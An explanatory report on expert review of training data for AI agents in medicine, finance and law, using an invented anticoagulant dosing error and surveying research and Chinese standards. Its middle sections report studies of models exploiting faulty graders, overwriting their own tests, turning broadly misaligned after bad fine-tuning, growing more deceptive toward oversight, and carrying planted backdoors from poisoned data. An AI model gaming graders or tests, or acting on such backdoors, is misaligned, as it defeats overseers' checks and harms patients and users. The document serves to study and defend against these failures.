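# Human review of training data for AI agents in high-risk domains

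## What is human review of agent training data?

In human review of agent training data, people inspect and approve the material an AI agent will learn from before training begins. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using software tools such as databases and browsers. Developers are training agents for medicine, finance, law and other high-risk domains, where an agent's mistake can seriously harm someone's health, safety, money, liberty or rights. In these domains, the data is usually approved, corrected or rejected by an expert reviewer, a person with professional competence in the field, such as a pharmacist or tax lawyer. Whether the law requires this review depends on the country and how the agent is used.

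People were checking training data before AI agents existed. For a model that reads scans, a radiologist might look at one image and confirm or change one label. Agents learn largely from trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one agent's attempt at a task: the instructions, reasoning, tool calls, their results and the final answer. It can run to dozens of steps, and the reviewer has to decide whether the whole trajectory is fit for an agent to copy.

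### Training after the base model

A language model starts as a base model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training small agents, gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to follow one another in ordinary text. Post-training, which usually proceeds in stages, turns this predictor into something that does a job.

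Training starts with imitation. Developers collect example trajectories and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each token the example's author wrote. The model learns formats, tool names and the usual order of work, but it also learns any mistakes, because the calculation treats the whole example as correct. Imitation is also known to be weak at teaching judgement. Verma trained a model on expert records in which people searched, found too little and searched again. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

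In preference training, people compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one, or a second model trained to predict human choices does this instead. Training then shifts the model towards the preferred kind of answer. Padding and flattery can lead either kind of judge to prefer a worse answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from examples. It works in an environment, which is software where an agent can act, such as a copy of a hospital records system with fictional patients. A grader (a program, a model or a person) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When no simple program can tell good work from bad, the grader follows a rubric, a written list of criteria. An agent trained this way can outperform its teachers, but only at what the grader measures. In one of Verma's runs, the training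 score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Many projects combine the stages. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes a small model for office work that first learned to imitate filtered expert trajectories and then went through reinforcement learning against a rubric. The developers based the reward only on the finished document, with no explicit penalty for faulty tool calls, because they did not want to push the model towards particular tools. That is sensible for spreadsheets, but in prescribing, such a reward would miss intermediate faults like a skipped allergy check.

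### Where data enter, and what a reviewer can inspect

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) sorts training methods by whether the trajectories come from outside suppliers or from the model's own attempts. For review, this split matters more than the names of the algorithms. Supplied trajectories exist before training, so a person can read every one. When the model generates its own during training, a person can approve in advance only the tasks, environment, grader and rubric used to produce and score them.

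| What enters training | What a reviewer can inspect | What is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Example written by an expert | Every step, and the expert's reasons if the expert recorded them | Habits the expert follows without writing them down |
| Synthetic trajectory, generated by a model | Every step, tool result and answer | One error repeated across thousands of items |
| Log of a deployed agent | What the agent did, and how the user or clinician responded | What happened to the patient afterwards |
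| Preference pair | Both answers and the choice between them | The reason for the choice |
| Task and environment | Instructions, starting records, the rules built into the tools | Situations that no task covers |
| Grader and rubric | The code or criteria, and scores on trial attempts | Bad behaviour that will earn a high score later |

Synthetic trajectories are attractive because training on them can improve a model's performance. In *EHR-Complex* (2026), a benchmark built on hospital records, researchers had one large model generate 6,000 trajectories and trained smaller models to imitate them. One of these, Qwen3-32B, improved from 0.36 to 0.55 on tasks of the same kind. The researchers presented the examples as successful runs. Success is a natural filter, but a run can succeed by a method that a hospital would not want repeated.

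Models can write the tasks and graders too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, built a pipeline in which AI models invent a person, fill that person's computer with files and accounts, set a task and write the program that grades it. Automated checks then remove faulty tasks. The grading program checks the computer's starting state, its final state and the agent's answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria. The score is 1 if every criterion is met and 0 otherwise. A requirement missing from the list doesn't affect the score, so an expert who reviews a grader has to look for missing criteria as well as wrong ones.

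Medical environments raise the same difficulty. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trains a clinical agent that questions a simulated patient by text and submits a diagnosis, an urgency level and a management plan, which an automatic grader then scores. *TeleMedBench* (2026) is a simulated online clinic for testing such agents. Its software checks that an order has the right format and a valid identifier, but does not screen for allergies, duplicate drugs or interactions; the benchmark assesses clinical appropriateness in a separate evaluation. Anyone who reused such a clinic for training would have to include that evaluation in the grader, and a clinician reviewing the environment would want to see where it takes place. Experts can also help with the scoring. *APTER* (2026), a training method based on expert-grounded rubrics, can use human scores, when available, to replace or calibrate the AI judge's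 scores.

### An invented example: the repeat prescription

The running example is an invented hospital that wants an agent to prepare repeat prescriptions. The agent's developer has assembled 10,000 trajectories for imitation training, most of them synthetic. Each trajectory begins with a request for more of a medicine and ends with either a draft prescription or a referral to a pharmacist.

One of the 10,000 concerns a woman of 82 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. She takes rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that makes blood clot less easily). The trajectory goes like this:

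1. The agent reads the request: a further supply of rivaroxaban, 20 mg once a day.
2. It opens her record and finds the diagnosis, a weight of 54 kg and no allergies.
3. It runs an interaction check against her other medicines, which comes back clear.
4. It fetches her latest blood results: creatinine 85 µmol/L, and an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, the laboratory's standard measure of kidney function) of 55.
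5. It looks up the dosing rule: 20 mg if kidney function is 50 or more, 15 mg if it is lower.
6. It notes that 55 is above 50 and keeps the dose.
7. It drafts the prescription for 20 mg and adds a summary stating that it has checked kidney function and found the dose appropriate.

The mistake is in step 6. The threshold of 50 refers to creatinine clearance, a different estimate of kidney function, which accounts for age and body weight. For a woman, the usual formula (Cockcroft-Gault) is (140 − age) × weight × 1.04 ÷ creatinine. Here that gives 58 × 54 × 1.04 ÷ 85, or about 38 ml/min. At that level, BLMK ICB's *Guidelines for oral anticoagulation of patients with non-valvular atrial fibrillation* (2026), from the National Health Service body for Bedfordshire, Luton and Milton Keynes, set the dose at 15 mg, so the dose in the draft is a third too high.

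Real prescribers make this error. *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment*, from the British medicines regulator MHRA, says eGFR is suitable for most drugs and most adults, but advises using creatinine clearance for this family of anticoagulants and for patients aged 75 and over. The MHRA had received a report of an elderly patient whose starting dose was based on eGFR. The dose was too high, and the patient had a significant bleed.

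Very little in the trajectory looks wrong. The blood result and the dosing rule are genuine, 55 is above the threshold of 50, and 20 mg is a standard dose. It also matches her previous prescription, which was right two years earlier, when she weighed 66 kg, her creatinine was 74, and her clearance was about 56. A general reader would see a careful agent that checked her kidney function, but a pharmacist would stop at the combination of age, low weight and this particular drug.

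Making the agent call a creatinine clearance calculator would help, but someone would still have to know which one to use. NI Formulary's *Atrial fibrillation*, Northern Ireland's prescribing guidance, warns that the calculators built into family doctors' computer systems are unreliable for these doses. Once a pharmacist has identified the fault, however, a programmer can write a rule to check the other 9,999 trajectories for it.

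### Why a trajectory is harder to check than a label

The prescription error shows up in the final result as a wrong dose. Often, though, the result is right and only the way the agent reached it is wrong. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They tested three models released in 2025 on simulated airline and retail customer service, where the standard score depends on the outcome. They then counted a success only if the agent had also met six other conditions, such as obeying company policy and reporting data truthfully. Between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one condition. In retail, Mistral-Large-3's success rate dropped from 68% to 16%, and GPT-5's from 79% to 58%.

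An AI judge did most of that assessment. The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This makes the finding hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. Two of the six conditions concern service quality, so some of these runs were annoying rather than harmful. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with a procedural violation in 48 of 58 perfectly scored runs (83%). That figure should be discounted more, because one common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the rules of the test but need not have affected the outcome.

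The faults that matter in a high-risk domain are more like those on the *HINTBench* (2026) checklist, such as skipping a mandatory check before an irreversible action or reporting success after a tool has returned an error. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that issues a refund without confirming that the customer is eligible. If the customer happens to be eligible, the answer looks perfect, but a model that imitates the run learns to skip the check and may later refund someone who isn't eligible. For this reason, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), an agent safety project from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, judges each run by its complete record.

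Written procedures make such faults easier to find, but Cao and colleagues can test whether a policy was followed only where one exists. They say their method does not cover experts' unwritten norms. Much of what a pharmacist would bring to reviewing the 10,000 trajectories is knowledge of such norms.

The length of agent runs also makes them hard to review. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, failed runs averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. The researchers found unguided reading so slow that they had an AI model mark suspicious passages first. The 1,794 coding runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) averaged around 35 steps each, for a total of more than 63,000. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that an AI judge had already flagged, which took about 20 minutes per trajectory in customer service and 30 in data analysis.

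People also find it much easier to agree on whether a run failed than on where it failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed in 89% to 99% of cases on whether a computer-use agent had completed its task. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs asked to identify the exact step that caused a failure agreed only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. The two studies used different tasks, and the annotators in both were students of computing or AI, so the results may not hold for pharmacists. Still, the difference matters when deciding what to ask of reviewers, because rejecting a bad trajectory requires only the verdict, while correcting it requires identifying the step. Tools such as *Annotrace* (2026) are meant to help with correction by breaking a run into steps that a person can label one by one.

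### Gates, spot checks and approval in use

A human review gate is a rule that data may not enter training until a named person or role has approved it. Reviewers can inspect every item, which is called full review, or use acceptance sampling, in which they inspect a random sample and accept or reject the whole batch based on the defects they find.

A spot check does not stop a batch from being used for training. Suppose a pharmacist at the invented hospital reads 200 randomly chosen trajectories, finds six with a wrong dose and corrects them, and the developer then trains on the whole batch. At the sample's defect rate of 3%, the training data would still contain roughly 290 bad trajectories. Under a gate with acceptance sampling, the same six defects could have stopped the batch if the hospital had set a limit on defects beforehand.

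Review after training means testing the finished model or tracing its errors back to the data. It can catch problems that nobody would spot by reading the data, but by then the model has already learned from the bad examples.

People most easily confuse a gate with human approval of an agent's actions in use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes an example, a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a licensed physician must approve every renewal in the first phase before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second phase, the physician reviews each renewal soon after it is issued, and in the third, physicians check random samples. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board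 had signed a letter urging suspension, but the state refused, citing the physician's review of every renewal. A separate agreement with the company Legion, which the Utah Department of Commerce also describes, sets numerical thresholds for the stages: physicians review the first 250 requests before release and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, then review the next 1,000 after release, with a threshold of 99%.

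These physicians protect the patient whose renewal they are reviewing, but they do not approve the examples the system learned from. If the model had learned an error such as treating eGFR as creatinine clearance, they would have to catch it with every similar patient until someone corrected the model. Their decisions could become useful training data, since each records what the AI proposed and what a physician thought of it. If a developer collects those records for the next round of training, a review gate would apply to them as it would to any other data.

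## What happens when bad data reach training?

Reviewing data before training takes time and money, and its value depends on how much damage bad examples do if they are left in. Researchers have measured this by training models on data with known faults and comparing them with models trained on clean data. Ordinary mistakes mostly make a model less accurate. A faulty grader can make it useless, and deliberately bad advice can change its behaviour on subjects the advice didn't cover. An expert would spot some of these defects at once but couldn't detect others by reading the examples.

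### Wrong answers

Until recently, researchers disagreed about whether wrong answers do much harm in reinforcement learning. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that many of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier experiment by Shao and colleagues were correct. In that experiment, a model trained only on those answers came within 5% of a model trained on right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Zhu and Kang checked a random 20 of the answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking software had not recognised a right answer in an unfamiliar form.

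Zhu and Kang removed about 16% of the dataset and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With every answer wrong, the model scored 9 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less harm, with an average loss of about 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. They also tried five algorithms meant to make training more stable or more tolerant of errors. With half the answers wrong, all five scored 3 to 7 points lower than ordinary training on clean data.

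Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to agent work. BIRD is a dataset of questions about databases, each with a query that a person wrote to answer it. They checked 600 of these items and found mistakes in 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, to write a query, run it and revise it. Models trained on the original items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. This result is more useful than most in this field because the mistakes were real human ones in a published dataset, although few developers would knowingly accept an error rate of 62%.

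Expert review could have caught these mistakes, since that is how Zhu and Kang found them. One of them or a co-worker corrected each query, a second person checked the correction, and a third settled the only two disagreements. An algorithm designed for wrong labels left the models 5.1% to 16.3% behind those trained on corrected queries, so the practical remedy was to fix the labels and train again.

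### Graders that reward the wrong thing

A faulty grader can affect every attempt the model makes, while a wrong label affects only one task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Random grading errors are the mildest kind. If a grader randomly passes a fraction *a* of bad attempts and fails a fraction *b* of good ones, the useful part of the training signal shrinks to 1 − *a* − *b*. A grader that passes 10% of bad attempts and fails 20% of good ones leaves 0.7 of the signal, so the model learns more slowly. If this value is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, training pushes the model towards bad work. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500 after they reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, against 76% with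 correct rewards. But the formula is only a rough guide, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, where the formula predicts slower learning.

Errors are much more harmful when the model can trigger them at will. Egashira and colleagues built a grader for arithmetic tasks that wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python". A model trained with this grader got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct grader. When the word triggered a wrong pass only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. AI judges can fail in the same way even when nobody plants the fault. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, a judge tended to accept phrases that sound like the start of an argument, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

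Some faulty graders do little damage. Zhang and colleagues trained a model against programming tests that some incorrect programs could pass. Its training score rose by about 8 points, while its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The model had no general way to write incorrect programs that passed the tests, so it had nothing to learn from the gaps.

In a medical example from the survey, better judging couldn't make up for a rubric that described good answers badly. With a weak AI judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. Even so, when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained one on 78% of prompts.

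In the invented hospital, a grader that compared eGFR with the threshold of 50 would make the same mistake for every patient like the 82-year-old woman, and it would give full marks to an agent that also used eGFR. A pharmacist who read the grader's dosing rule could catch this before training. The "Thought Process:" failure is harder to catch in advance, because such outputs may be rare or absent until the model has learned that they earn reward. Someone therefore also has to check what the model produces during training.

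Examples that a model learns to imitate can also teach it to cheat later. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on records of coding work, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and then put them through reinforcement learning in an environment where a model could overwrite its own tests. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that skipped the imitation stage also learned to cheat, but their real performance levelled off. A programmer reading one of the bad records could see the cheating, although a spot check might miss such a small share. Keeping only the records in which the work was actually correct removed the inherited cheating.

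Correcting for a faulty grader during training is possible but difficult. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty grader with a perfect one. To prevent collapse, they had to use the perfect grader on every second step, and the model still kept producing the trigger word. Fixing the grader before training looks easier. In an audit of graders for tool-using agents, closing the loopholes cut successful cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. However, the audit tested models that had already been trained, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents against faulty graders of this kind.

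### Confidently wrong advice

The damage described so far stays within the task, but bad examples can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose solutions contained security holes, with no warning to the user. When they asked it questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human interests, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For example, the fine-tuned model recommended hiring a hitman to deal with an unwanted husband. The researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task emergent misalignment.

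In the original tests, the same code did not have this effect when the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. A reviewer therefore has to read each response together with the request, because a wrong dose in an exercise about spotting errors is a different training example from a wrong dose recommended to a patient.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the work to professional advice. The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields caused broad misalignment, and the subtle errors had slightly more effect than the obvious ones. The reasoning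 model o3-mini also became misaligned in many of the fields they tried when a grader rewarded it for bad advice during reinforcement learning, even though it saw no written examples. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

Other models and datasets show the same pattern. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found the effect in their main model, OLMo 3 7B, and in ten others with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

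### How much bad advice does it take?

All of those experiments used only bad fine-tuning examples, but real datasets are rarely all bad. *Activation Oracles* (2025) and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) report experiments that mixed in good examples, as Wang and colleagues did.

| Study | Model | Bad share of the fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
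|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 25% subtly wrong health advice | Mild effect |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75% insecure code | Mild effect |
| *Activation Oracles* | Two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters | 50% bad medical, financial or sports advice | 18% in one of six model-and-data combinations, negligible in the rest |
| Dubiński and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20% insecure code | Under 0.4%, but 22.3% when the prompt resembled a coding task |
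| Paulo and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | 100%, but only about 300 examples | About as many as with all 5,900 bad examples (roughly 45%) |

Together, these results suggest that good examples weaken the effect of bad ones, and that the number of bad examples matters less than one might expect. Three hundred bad examples on their own had as much effect as 5,900, while in the health experiment, about 1,500 bad examples mixed with 4,500 good ones had only a mild effect. Removing only part of the bad data from a thoroughly bad dataset is therefore unlikely to help much. When Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of the bad career advice, misalignment stayed near 45%. Removing the 20% they calculated to be most influential lowered it only to about 40%.

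The last column of the table can also mislead, as the row for Dubiński and colleagues shows. Their model looked safe in the usual tests, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. But when they told it to answer as a Python string, it gave misaligned answers. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. With 20% fish recipes, the model gave normal answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The safe recipes had confined the problem to one subject, so a general test would miss it.

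Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened it, and suppressing it made the model behave better. On this account, wrong advice strengthens a character that the model already learned to imitate from ordinary text, so the model also takes on that character's other habits. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model's whole character changes in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They tested 12 combinations of models (14 billion to 32 billion parameters) and datasets, and found that misbehaviour was strongest on questions the original model represented as similar to the training examples (an average correlation of −0.73 with distance). Rewriting the same content in another format, such as code instead of advice, cut misalignment by about half.

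The disagreement matters to a hospital because, if Li and colleagues are right, an agent trained on bad prescribing data will behave worst when someone asks about prescribing, which is the job it will be doing there. The fish recipe example also suggests this.

An expert would catch most of this bad advice. Wang and colleagues describe the obvious errors as often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. Even the subtler ones are factual errors that a competent professional could be expected to recognise. Software may catch them too. A safety classifier tested by Paulo and colleagues almost perfectly separated good advice from bad in an even mix of the two. However, these were synthetic errors written to be wrong, and an honest mistake like the one in the rivaroxaban example would probably be harder for software to recognise.

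Later training repairs much of the damage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers to their test questions were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. Dubiński and colleagues showed that such a repair can be incomplete. After 10,000 good examples, their model still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of coding-style prompts, about ten times its rate on ordinary ones. That is a large improvement, but a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have missed the remaining misalignment. Steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, was less effective. On the Llama model trained on financial advice, it reduced misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

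### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker who plants bad examples can choose them to do the most harm and to be hard to find. Researchers call this data poisoning. One form creates a backdoor, in which the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what were then the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data that were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough for the attack to succeed, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from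 more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. Earlier work had treated the share as decisive, which implied that an attacker would need more documents as models grew. The number also mattered more when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful answers after a trigger. This second result is more relevant to agent training, because fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and an attacker might be among them. The researchers note that the practical feasibility of such an attack has been studied less. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to install and measure, so the findings don't show that 250 documents could teach a model a complicated harmful habit.

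Medical misinformation in training data can make a model less accurate without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation produced models that were more likely to repeat medical errors. Carew, summarising the study for doctors, notes that it used only one training dataset. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports, using real patient data, that poisoned examples in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, could manipulate both open and proprietary models on questions of prevention, diagnosis and treatment.

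A doctor who read one of the false medical documents would probably recognise it as false, and anyone would notice a page of gibberish, but reviewers have to find these documents first. Nobody can read all 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, though a hospital could in principle have someone read all 10,000 of its trajectories. A random sample would often miss a handful of planted items. Expert review before fine-tuning also does not undo the effects of poisoned data in the base model's earlier training.

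In experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data weakened backdoors, but slowly. Backdoors that had worked almost perfectly at first faded at different rates depending on how the bad examples had been mixed in, and the researchers could not say why. Researchers studying the medical models proposed a separate check to catch false statements. According to the news report *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, it could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content.

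### Traits that a reader cannot see

In one experiment, Betley and colleagues used data that contained no advice. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the numbers alone. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, mainly when a question had the same format as the training data. An alert reader might have noticed a problem because numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appeared often.

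Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a version that is harder to notice, which they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. A "teacher" model is told to love cats, for example, and then generates unrelated output, such as more numbers in a sequence. A "student" model trains on that output, which never mentions cats. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat, and may start its answer with "Purrfect!"

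Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced it in Gemma-3-4B. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't easily test that explanation on the models where the effect was most reliable. Even if the explanation is correct, the problem would remain for the many developers who use LoRA.

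Expert review does not protect against this problem, because each item is harmless and may be correct. A pharmacist could approve every dose in the invented hospital's synthetic trajectories and still be unable to tell whether the model that wrote them had an unwanted trait. It would help to record which model generated the data and under what instructions, and to test both that model and the finished agent. There is little evidence on whether later training removes such a trait. A fondness for cats is also very different from a dangerous prescribing habit, and this is more a reason to track where synthetic data comes from than to avoid it.

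### From experiments to working agents

These experiments make bad data look more dangerous in some respects than it usually is. Most of the work on emergent misalignment used deliberately wrong answers written by a model. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text written by people, and in those tests broad misalignment appeared only when the model had become slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned to begin with. These results don't imply that a prescribing agent will become malicious because 3% of its examples contain an accidental dosing error.

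Most of the models were also chatbots or maths solvers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. The commercial models in the misalignment experiments, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Better models may not be safer in this respect, since Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time in GPT-4o and about 50% of the time in the newer GPT-4.1.

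The outcomes are also very different from clinical harm. Researchers counted wrong maths answers or alarming replies to questions such as how to make money quickly. Zhu and Kang's database experiment comes closest to testing a working agent, with real human errors, tool use and large models. It supports the modest conclusion that uncorrected expert mistakes make an agent noticeably worse at its job.

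In high-risk work, though, an average loss of accuracy can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 trajectories concern older, lighter patients taking drugs like rivaroxaban, and all 100 make the eGFR mistake. The error rate is 1% for the dataset but 100% for those patients. An agent that learned the examples faithfully would still be right about 99% of the time in an overall test, much as the model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave normal answers until someone mentioned fishing. Measuring the harm directly would require training two prescribing agents, one with the 100 errors and one without, and comparing the doses they draft for these patients.

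## What do laws and regulators require?

Lawmakers have mostly let developers decide how to check training data. None of the main rules in China, the European Union or the United States requires a pharmacist, lawyer or banker to read every example before an agent learns from it. China comes closest, with a national standard that requires a person to approve every item of data meant to make a model's answers safer, but only to sample the data meant to teach it a job. EU law will require developers of high-risk systems to keep errors out of training data as far as possible, but not until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of medical software to explain who labelled their data and how, while the model risk guidance for banks does not cover generative AI.

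### China: full review for safety data, samples for the rest

Three Chinese national standards on generative AI took effect on 1 November 2025. The broadest, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), covers the training data, models and user protections of companies that offer generative AI to the public. Its section on annotation is unusually specific about who must check what. Annotation here includes writing a model answer to a prompt and ranking several answers, as well as attaching labels, so the section covers much of the material for imitation and preference training.

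Developers have to separate annotated data into functional data, which teach a model to carry out a task, and safety data, which teach it to give safer answers. A person must check a sample from every batch of functional data. If the sample contains inaccurate content, the developer has to annotate the batch again, and if it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the developer has to discard the batch. Each item of safety data needs approval from at least one reviewer.

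The rule for safety data requires people to review every item before the data is used. The rule for functional data resembles acceptance sampling, but it sets no minimum sample size and no numerical limit on defects. On its face, this second rule would let a developer comply by reading ten items from a batch of 10,000.

The invented hospital's trajectories would count as functional data because they teach an agent to prepare prescriptions. A reviewer following the standard might never read the trajectory about the 82-year-old woman.

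Some medical examples could count as safety data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), the companion standard on annotation (GB/T 45674-2025), gives examples of both functional and safety data. It classifies a travel question about Beijing as functional. Its safety examples include a request for help downloading pirated software, with a model answer that refuses, and a question about building a perpetual motion machine, with an answer explaining that physics rules it out. Similarly, a trajectory in which the agent refuses to double a patient's anticoagulant dose could qualify as safety data. The hospital would then have to read every refusal but only a sample of its prescriptions, although a wrong prescription is at least as dangerous as a badly worded refusal.

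### What "safety" means in the Chinese standards

GB/T 45654 defines safety in terms of 31 risks, many of them unrelated to physical harm. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the country's image. Others concern discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and infringements of people's rights, such as defamation.

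CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard into English. It has also translated an early draft of the annotation standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). In its note on the draft, CSET says the definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A person who approves safety data item by item is therefore enforcing political limits as well as protecting users, so the rule's strictness is poor evidence that Chinese regulators consider these data the most dangerous to patients or borrowers.

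Two of the 31 risks do concern the quality of information in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. These are content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception" and content that contains no gross error but cannot help the user. The 20 mg dose of rivaroxaban would not easily fit either category, since the same dose is right for many other patients.

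GB/T 45654 also lists sensitive uses: critical information infrastructure, social governance, public security, automatic control, medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. Companies that offer a service for these uses need protective measures suited to the risk. The list is part of the rules on running a service and doesn't affect the rules on annotation, so a company that builds a medical model still only has to review a sample of its functional data.

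### Who reviews, and what records they keep

Under both standards, no one may both annotate and review data in the same task. The annotation standard also provides for arbitrators, who settle disagreements between annotators (adjudication), and supervisors, who spot-check everyone else's work. The draft barred anyone from holding more than one role in a task. The final text bars only the combination of annotator and reviewer, so a small team could have the same person review and arbitrate.

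The annotation standard also requires developers to discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety items fail verification. It sets no such limit for functional data, and its wording on repairs is looser than that of GB/T 45654. Developers must re-annotate inaccurate content, but it is unclear whether that means the faulty items or the whole batch.

Software can do part of the checking. In a manual check, people who did not work on the batch inspect a random sample. In a mixed check, software examines the annotations, then people inspect a random sample of its findings. A developer could use mixed checks to screen functional data largely by machine, but a reviewer would still have to approve every safety item.

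The record-keeping rules are more demanding. For every correction, the developer must record the original and corrected annotations, who made each one and when, and someone must check the corrected version. Arbitrators record their decisions. The developer must also record who did each verification, when, what they found and what happened next. If a pharmacist at the invented hospital changed 20 mg to 15 mg in a trajectory, an inspector could trace the change to that pharmacist.

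Annotators and reviewers must take training and pass an examination on the relevant laws, the annotation rules, the software, safety risks and data security, but they don't need a professional licence in the subject of the data. An office worker who passed the examination could approve a batch of prescriptions, and would probably miss the rivaroxaban error.

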